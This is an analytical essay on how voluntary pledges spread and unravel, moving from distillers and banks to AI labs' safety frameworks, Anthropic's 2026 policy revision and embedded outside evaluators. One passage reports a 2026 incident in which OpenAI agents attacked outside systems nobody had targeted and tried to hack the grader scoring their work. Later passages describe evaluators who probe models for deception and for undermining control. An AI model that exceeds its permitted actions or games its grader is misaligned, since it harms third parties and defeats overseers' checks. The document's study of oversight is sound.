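Unlike the banks, the distillers kept their promise for 48 years. But it may have constrained them less than it seemed to. If the networks would have refused the commercials anyway, distillers gave up little until cable and independent stations offered another place to advertise. The networks kept refusing for years after the promise ended. Distillers also kept their promises about what advertisements could contain. DISCUS's *Semi Annual Code Report July 2005 December 2005* reports 100% compliance by members with its review board's decisions. That is the trade body's own count, but such rules are much easier to follow than staying off television.

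### How leaving differs from joining

The first bank to leave an alliance takes all the blame, and banks that leave later share it. Suppose public anger does 12 units of harm in total, split equally among the banks that leave, and that after an election, staying does six banks 13, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 3 units of harm. The first bank leaves because 12 is less than 13. The second would now bear 6 instead of 12, which is less than its 7, so it leaves too, and the other four follow for the same reason. The later exits required both the pressure from the election and the first exit. If staying had done the first bank only 11 units of harm, all six would have stayed, even though the election had made membership more harmful to each of them.

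Praise for joining is diluted in the same way, because the tenth bank to join makes fewer headlines than the first, but this dilution slows further joining. Campaigners can compensate by pressuring the companies that still refuse. When members are leaving, the alliance's opponents can likewise pressure those that remain.

Companies can also join a pledge together more easily than they can leave it without anyone noticing who went first. The 43 founding banks all signed at the launch, so none took the risk of going first. One bank had to leave first, and once Goldman did, the others could leave with hardly a word. GTR reported that the banks gave no official reasons for leaving, whereas a company that joins a pledge usually wants everybody to know why.

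In both cases, companies changed their conduct before the formal promise changed. Seagram was running broadcast ads months before DISCUS dropped the ban, and the US banks' fossil fuel financing jumped before they resigned. Anyone watching for a reverse cascade among AI companies would therefore learn more by checking whether safety tests get shorter or evaluators get less access than by reading announcements.

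A firm doesn't have to be the largest in its industry to start a reverse cascade. Goldman Sachs was the first of the six US banks to leave, and it did about half as much fossil fuel financing as JPMorgan, which left last. A leading firm's exit may still matter more than its entry. The best example is a sister alliance for asset managers, which suspended its activities shortly after BlackRock, the largest firm in the business, left in January 2025. The alliance relaunched in February 2026 with weaker targets, according to Gratton (2026).

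There is still reason to expect a leader's exit to carry more weight than its original promise, because by then the company has learned from experience how burdensome the promise is. Rivals could have drawn a lesson about that burden from Anthropic's revision of its safety policy in 2026.

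## AI companies' record from 2019 to mid-2026

Other AI companies have copied Anthropic's safety policy, first published in 2023, more than any other commitment. They already had the examples of OpenAI, which held back a text generator in 2019, and IBM, which gave up facial recognition in 2020. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay the full cost of its data centres' electricity.

### OpenAI's slow release of GPT-2

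In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that people might use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI called this a staged release and used the months in between to look for misuse and discuss norms for responsible publication with other researchers.

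By August, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted an approach similar to OpenAI's. But that same month two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding, and in September Salesforce released a slightly larger model all at once.

A norm of withholding dangerous models works only if almost everyone follows it, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small team releases it. OpenAI's restraint was also partly a strategic substitute, meaning that it gave others more reason to publish. The Brown copy attracted attention mainly because nobody could get the original.

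OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2 after nine months, having found minimal evidence of misuse. It was much more restrictive with its next model, GPT-3, selling access from 2020 without releasing the weights. Other leading companies also kept their best models to themselves, but that doesn't show they accepted OpenAI's argument about safety, because withholding a model also stops rivals from using it for free. Stability AI tried a staged release in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the model's weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered access through a hosted service.

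*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access to a model. Outside testers chosen by the company might worry about losing their access if they published unflattering results. Embedded evaluators would have the same worry if the company could dismiss them.

### Facial recognition and the police

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM's chief executive told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. On 10 June Amazon barred police from using its own software, Rekognition, for a year. On 11 June Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

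The protests over Floyd's death were a strong shared cause of the three companies' announcements. Civil liberties groups had pressed Amazon for two years without success, and a letter from IBM probably would not have changed its mind in an ordinary month. But IBM's letter probably affected the timing. If each company had picked a day at random from the 30 after Floyd's death, the three announcements would have fallen within three days of one another only about 4% of the time. The protests were largest in early June, which could also have brought the announcements close together.

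The promises cost IBM and Microsoft little revenue. IBM's facial recognition business was small, and Microsoft said it hadn't been selling the technology to American police departments. Police could still buy it from specialist firms such as Clearview AI and NEC.

All three promises outlasted the protests, partly because they were narrow. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in May 2021. The ban covers police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, but not searches for missing people. In January 2024 a Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project involving Rekognition. In 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract for a British government biometrics system that would include face matching, and said this was consistent with its promise. Microsoft tightened its policy in 2024 by extending its ban on facial recognition for American police to the service through which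 it sells OpenAI's models.

### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy was a set of if-then promises. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic hoped rivals would adopt similar policies. It calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete to match one another's safety practices.

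Anthropic (2026) counted this as a success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024, after eight months. Four days later, Britain and South Korea opened a summit in Seoul at which 16 companies promised to write such frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the only ones of the 16 that had already released detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities.

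Four more companies made the Seoul commitments later, bringing the total to 20. METR found in a new edition of its comparison that twelve of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025. IBM and Samsung had published narrower documents. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the other six (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published nothing of the kind.

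Anthropic's example does not explain all of this. METR had introduced the idea in 2023, and Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, had helped to develop and pitch it, so OpenAI may have been listening to the same people as Anthropic. The British government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. The companies at Seoul had agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI did so that month. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 frameworks by November 2025, more than half of them announced that year.

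Anthropic's policy probably made it easier for other companies to write their own by giving them a model. Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, observe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that many companies based their frameworks on it. A deadline can explain why companies published frameworks, but not why so many of the frameworks were much alike.

### What the frameworks required

The table compares six companies' frameworks as they stood in December 2025, using the passages METR collected. The third column shows the threshold for biological or chemical weapons.

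| Company | First published | What counted as dangerous | What the company had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make a weapon | Pause training if the model needed better security than the company had |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Helping novices to create a known threat | Withhold the model until safeguards were sufficient, and halt development at a higher, "Critical" level until it had specified safeguards |
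| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Helping groups with few or moderate resources to cause extra harm on a severe scale | Go ahead once it judged the risk acceptable |
| Meta | February 2025 | Uniquely enabling an attack that could be catastrophic | Stop development if it couldn't reduce the risk |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Meaningfully helping a moderately skilled person to make a known weapon | Pause development and deployment if it couldn't sufficiently reduce the risk |
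| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Answering 1 in 20 or more restricted biology and chemistry questions | Not deploy the model |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft set similar thresholds, but they might still treat equally dangerous models differently. Meta's word "uniquely" could let it conclude that its own model enables nothing new if a rival's model already gives attackers the same help. xAI's numbers are the easiest to check, but its limit for dishonesty was lenient. It required a rate below 1 in 2 on a standard test, so a model that was dishonest 49% of the time on it would pass.

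METR found that nine of the twelve companies had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. These counts are generous, because METR includes Google DeepMind in both even though the passage it quotes lists examples of when the risk would be acceptable and does not mention pausing. OpenAI's framework gives its leadership the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove leaders' power to override its internal safety advisers. The institute also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

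Companies promised least on outside checks. All twelve mentioned some form of accountability, but much of it was internal. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reported that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning reviews of whether they followed their own frameworks. Under Anthropic's current policy, an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but does not assess whether its models are safe.

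### Whether companies acted on their thresholds

The thresholds did lead companies to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic introduced its stricter protections (ASL-3) in May 2025. They include classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers and block those that could help someone make a weapon. Some rivals have since introduced similar classifiers to block help with biological weapons.

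In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the policy's history, Karnofsky argues that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the policy. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and a public goal gave people a reason to cooperate. As an Anthropic employee who led the policy's revision, Karnofsky is not a neutral witness, but also admits failures. For example, some staff thought the security standard covered theft by sophisticated employees and others thought it didn't.

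On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from its security standard, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The standard first applied to a model that same month. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. That may be right, but a promise binds a company less than it appears to if the company can change it just before having to keep it.

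Anthropic has also reported smaller lapses. In its public history of the policy, it disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one set of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). The new version of the policy allowed six months between tests instead of three.

### Exits in case rivals don't keep up

METR's original 2023 proposal recommended an escape clause. A cautious company might continue development if careless developers were rushing ahead and it had exhausted other ways to stop them, but it would have to admit openly that continuing was no longer safe.

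Anthropic's first policy allowed it to relax its commitments only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In February 2025 Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did.

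In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and determine that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

The exits spread much as the thresholds had, and Anthropic was again early. A company can include an exit in good faith, since in the example of companies A and B, B could exploit A only because A had given up the threat to race again. But OpenAI can use its exit if just one rival behaves badly, and OpenAI decides whether that rival's safeguards are comparable. If every company has such an exit, the industry is only about as careful as its least careful company.

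### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy, ending a pledge that had lasted 29 months. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many people took this literally, including Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She understood it to mean that if Anthropic's models outgrew its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

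The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for everyone. Anthropic promises to keep at least its current protections against chemical and biological weapons. It will also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. Stronger measures, including security good enough to stop most attempts by governments to steal a model, now appear only as recommendations for the industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

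Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeated. Karnofsky went further and treated pausing as a strategic substitute, writing that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning".

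Anthropic also argued that its thresholds had turned out to be unclear. It had expected a model to cross one clearly, and thought this would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but couldn't show that it was high either. Nine months after introducing the stricter protections, and despite a large randomised trial, it still couldn't tell. Karnofsky feared that if Anthropic paused while the risk was this uncertain, others would think it was raising a false alarm.

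A third argument is that a strict penalty for finding danger can discourage people inside a company from finding it. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, which could have badly damaged the business. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models weren't that capable. Anthropic saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years, and no company could provide some of the security they required.

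This last argument is the strongest, because it would hold even if rivals were willing to pause. But it doesn't require Anthropic to drop the pledge. If the problem is that Anthropic judges its own models, having someone outside the company judge them would also solve it.

### The criticism

Williams and Freund worried mainly that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, doing so would have attracted scrutiny, perhaps from regulators as well. They also thought a pause would have sent a credible signal. A report concluding that the risk is unacceptable but that the company will proceed anyway would cause less alarm.

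Whether they or Karnofsky are right about the signal depends on what rivals would think Anthropic knew. In the Nottingham experiment, uninformed followers usually copied a leader who knew exactly what a contribution was worth. A company that pauses because it can't rule out a danger knows much less than that leader, and rivals with similar models share its uncertainty. A pause would still show that Anthropic was worried enough to accept losing money, which a risk report doesn't show.

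Williams and Freund came to view the policy more favourably after studying it closely. They preferred an honest statement of what Anthropic would do to a pledge it was unlikely to keep, and pointed out that the company had not lowered any existing protection. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, METR's Chris Painter liked the emphasis on public reporting but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually with no moment that sets off an alarm.

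Engadget linked the revision to pressure the Pentagon was putting on Anthropic at the time over limits on military use. That pressure may have influenced how people read the announcement, but it probably did not cause the change, since Karnofsky had been arguing for it for about a year.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the pause pledge partly with conditional commitments, which appear in an appendix to the new policy:

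- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make that argument for theirs, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and will delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safety measure, and Anthropic could do the same at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

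The first promise applies only when holding back requires a fairly small sacrifice. The second is close to the conditional commitment that worked in the example of A and B, but it requires every relevant competitor to qualify. If each of five rivals independently had an 80% chance of qualifying, all five would qualify only 33% of the time. Anthropic also needs "strong evidence" about its rivals' safety, and much of that evidence is secret. Outside evaluators at the other companies could supply it, but in February none of those companies had promised to admit them on such terms.

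In Granovetter's model, Anthropic's threshold for pausing rose from zero, at least on paper, to all of its leading rivals. If A's threshold rises that far in the chain of six firms, no firm pauses first, so none follows. Karnofsky would reply that the escape clause meant the threshold was never really zero, and that no frontier company would have paused alone for long anyway.

The third promise is more useful for spreading good practice. It commits Anthropic to follow as well as lead, and Williams and Freund urged other companies to copy it.

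### Did the revision start a reverse cascade?

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. By mid-2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all retreated from their pause pledges, and the Future of Life Institute asked Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding".

Anthropic's revision probably didn't cause all of this, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tied some of their promises to rivals' behaviour a year earlier. All the companies also faced faster competition and a US government that cared more about winning the AI race than about safety. Anthropic's exit may have made later retreats less embarrassing, as Goldman Sachs' exit did for the other banks, but no rival is on record as citing it as a reason.

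The retreat was also partial. Companies weakened their promises to stop, but they kept publishing frameworks, and Anthropic now publishes more about its risks than before. While the banks left their alliance, the AI companies kept their frameworks and made them less demanding, much as the alliance itself loosened its membership requirements before it closed.

### When Anthropic reached the threshold

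The end of the pledge soon mattered. The new policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the speed of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. Anthropic had previously interpreted one of the thresholds that would have required it to pause or slow down in the same way. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026, less than nine months after the revision, that it had met the threshold.

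The old policy might not have stopped Anthropic in November. It judged each model by its abilities, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models, not on what current ones had done. Anthropic might also have used the policy's escape clause. But companies often abandon a promise shortly before it becomes hard to keep, and the timing here fits that pattern.

When Anthropic reaches the threshold, the new policy requires it to take further measures but does not require it to stop. The company plans to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for threats, including threats from its own staff and models. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of its models' behaviour.

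The new arrangements for outside review had already produced a disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR had seen the private version and calculated from its figures a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic could remove confidential details from METR's review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

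Outside review therefore gave the public an independent opinion on whether Anthropic was near a threshold, which the pause pledge had never done, but it gave METR no power to act on that opinion. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The company had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it chose to do so this time without a pledge requiring it.

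### What became law

Anthropic also hoped its policy would influence legislation, and it partly succeeded. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to have safety frameworks describing how they set danger thresholds, reduce risks, review those risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and use outside assessors. New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contain similar requirements.

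This means a large company can no longer withdraw its framework in California just because a rival has, but it can still rewrite the framework to promise less.

SB 53 does not specify when companies must stop. The voluntary European code comes closer, since companies that sign it agree to proceed only if they judge the serious risks acceptable, but each company defines its own risk levels. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this rule.

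Karnofsky argues that publication became law and pausing didn't because legislators care a great deal about whether a rule would slow the industry, so they find it much easier to require what companies already do. By the time publication became law, a dozen companies were publishing frameworks, and none had paused under one. If Karnofsky is right, a leading company that wants a burdensome practice to become law has to carry it out first, and preferably persuade a few rivals to do the same.

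### Paying for data centres' electricity

On 13 January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay for the power and grid equipment that its data centres need, so that its neighbours' bills wouldn't rise. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) described the promise as an attempt to head off customers' anger and found it unclear how the company would keep it. Microsoft also promised to turn down local tax breaks and to replenish more water than it uses, according to tEDmag's *Microsoft Launches “Community First” AI Infrastructure Plan*.

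OpenAI made a similar promise about a week after Microsoft's announcement, and Anthropic did so in February. On 4 March, 50 days after the announcement, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a joint pledge at the White House.

Microsoft was first, but it was already under political pressure. President Trump was publicly demanding that technology companies "pay their own way", according to Latitude Media's *Microsoft to pay its own way for power hungry data centers*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it "politically unrealistic" to expect the public to bear the added cost. The companies also needed permission from local governments to build, and residents who expected higher bills threatened their chances of getting it. Microsoft therefore had reason to make a promise that pleased both Trump and local residents, whatever its rivals did.

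The second company followed the first within two days on facial recognition, about a week on electricity and three months on safety frameworks. This fits the idea that promises spread faster when politicians reward them, but the faster promises also required companies to give up less. Power Magazine reported that Amazon had published an analysis in December, which it had commissioned, concluding that its data centres already paid their full electricity costs. A company that believes this gives up almost nothing by signing a promise to pay them.

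The Seoul summit helps separate the two explanations because governments there rewarded companies for making a promise that could become expensive. Thirteen companies without a detailed framework promised there to write one. Most of those that kept the promise took about nine months, and several never wrote one. Political rewards can evidently get companies to sign even a demanding commitment in a day, but they do less to make companies carry it out.

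In May 2026 Microsoft was still telling communities, in the handout *Building Community-First Infrastructure* (2026), that it would pay rates high enough to cover its electricity costs. This will be harder to check than whether Amazon sells face comparison to a police department. Utilities and state regulators decide how to divide the cost of a new power line among customers, and they can reasonably disagree about how much of it a data centre caused. Smith blamed recent price rises mainly on inflation, supply problems and overdue grid repairs. Households can't tell from a higher bill whether Microsoft has broken its promise.

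## The 2026 call to slow AI development and the promise of embedded evaluators

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026 because it didn't want to stop while its rivals carried on. In June it called for a mechanism that would let the leading companies pause together. Anthropic argued that if one company paused alone, the only result would be a different front-runner. By the end of July, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies had signed a petition that made a similar argument, and Altman was discussing the subject with White House officials.

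### The summer before the essay

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face. Amodei later wrote that the agents had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their work. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and other companies.

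Late that month, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that AI might soon improve too fast for anyone to understand or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because each company was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". It did not ask any company to slow down. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the statement soon had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

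Of the 1,134 people who had signed by 28 July, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Almost a quarter signed anonymously, which fits Kuran's theory that people hide opinions they think will hurt them. One of the first signatories, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate.

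On 29 July Altman told reporters that pacing AI as it became more capable was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped to word the petition, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei's essay came out more than six weeks later.

### 12 September, hour by hour

Berkowitz gives the times of that Saturday's statements, in US Eastern time:

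- 10 a.m.: Amodei publishes a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- 11 a.m.: Musk quotes it and adds, "Dario is right."
- 12:30 p.m.: Altman writes, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier."
- 7 p.m.: Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, writes that the essay "points towards the right path forward", although "the details need working through".

Musk's reply was the most surprising because, as Berkowitz notes, he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down, though he did sign a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. Neither Meta nor Microsoft appears in Berkowitz's account of the day.

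The essay gives two reasons for slowing down: the July attack and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. Amodei thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the start of the summer. Amodei had seen little point in the pause others proposed in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. Current models are worth studying, and Amodei believed an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

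Anthropic committed to only the first of the essay's three steps, which is to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. The other two steps need agreement among companies and among governments. Even if companies in democratic countries agreed, Amodei wouldn't want American companies to slow down by more than their lead over Chinese companies.

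The essay therefore calls for the whole industry to slow down but doesn't commit Anthropic to any particular speed. A rival could match Anthropic's promise exactly by letting embedded evaluators into its offices, without slowing down.

Altman promised to do so, and said the same day that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI had reached the second of the four degrees of following by making the same promise in nearly the same words. Musk and Hassabis had only endorsed the aim.

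### A joint pledge with looser wording

On 29 September the promise of outside evaluation became a joint pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic and the other signatories pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". The accord sets no penalty for a company that fails to do so. Its deadlines fall in December, so on 5 December it was too early to say which companies had met them.

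Companies made a joint promise in the accord within 17 days of Amodei's essay. But the wording Anthropic quotes requires less than Amodei asked for. A company could meet it by partnering with an auditor who visits once a year and never sees an unreleased model.

The accord's looser wording mattered when OpenAI announced its programme in November. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. A joint pledge can bring in companies that wouldn't have acted alone, but it can also let a company that has already promised more meet an easier standard.

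### Evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic named its first partner six days after the essay. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test its models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic admitted that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

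On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require some redactions. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio is another of Anthropic's evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

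Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed the public what the arrangement could produce. The evaluators tried to work out how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the work. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

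The main measure was Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many tests of ability. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave only 1.4. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was "around twice" as fast and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, but called both judgements very uncertain.

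Readers can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason fits a policy of pacing, because publishing a faster way to train models would speed up everybody else. It also fits ordinary protection of trade secrets, and outsiders who can't see the redacted passages can't tell the two motives apart.

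METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making its models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. This is more troubling than the redactions. In Gan's model of a race, this division measures a lab's restraint, so anyone who wants to know whether Anthropic is pacing itself would ask for it first.

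The public still learned things through the arrangement that Anthropic hadn't disclosed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version of the company's August risk report called it "plausible" that AI was more than doubling the speed of the company's research, although the public version had ruled this out. Without METR, people outside the company would not have known that the two versions differed.

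METR had started this work on 12 August, a month before Amodei promised in his September essay to embed evaluators. The promise was therefore partly a description of something Anthropic was already doing. That made it easy to believe, but it also means the promise changed Anthropic's own conduct less than it seemed to.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different job:

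- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It has provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring systems as well.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
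- Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, is helping OpenAI to monitor and correct its training runs.

Goodfire's work differs from the rest because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought it looked more like contract work than evaluation, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce described its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce can publish only what it learns about released models, but it can give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

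That last restriction removes much of the reason for having embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued in September that tests just before release come too late. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. A dangerous model may also do its worst damage inside the company, long before release. Evaluators who can publish nothing about unreleased models cannot warn the public about these dangers.

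Apollo Research had asked for access equivalent to an employee's, but seven weeks later it accepted less. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI approves a list of employees they can talk to. If anyone else approaches them, they must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantial, NPR reported. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can report the refusal.

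Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx asked readers to imagine an "employee" who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. An engineer who has noticed a problem is more likely to mention it in a corridor than in a meeting the company has arranged, so assessors under this restriction could miss a good deal.

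OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, wrote that OpenAI was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. OpenAI's point about standards is fair, and Anthropic had also acknowledged the lack of them, but Altman had set a standard in September when he used the word "employee".

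Mowshowitz thought people should welcome the programme, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but should also insist that it did not fulfil the pledge. That seems right. The programme resembles the response in Bangladesh, where Walmart and Gap answered a demanding agreement with a similar but weaker one, except that OpenAI's own assessors have told the public how their access falls short.

### The arrangements compared

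METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Right to publish | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Most capable internal models, with raw reasoning | One month from 16 February 2026 | METR published a joint report | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR noted it |
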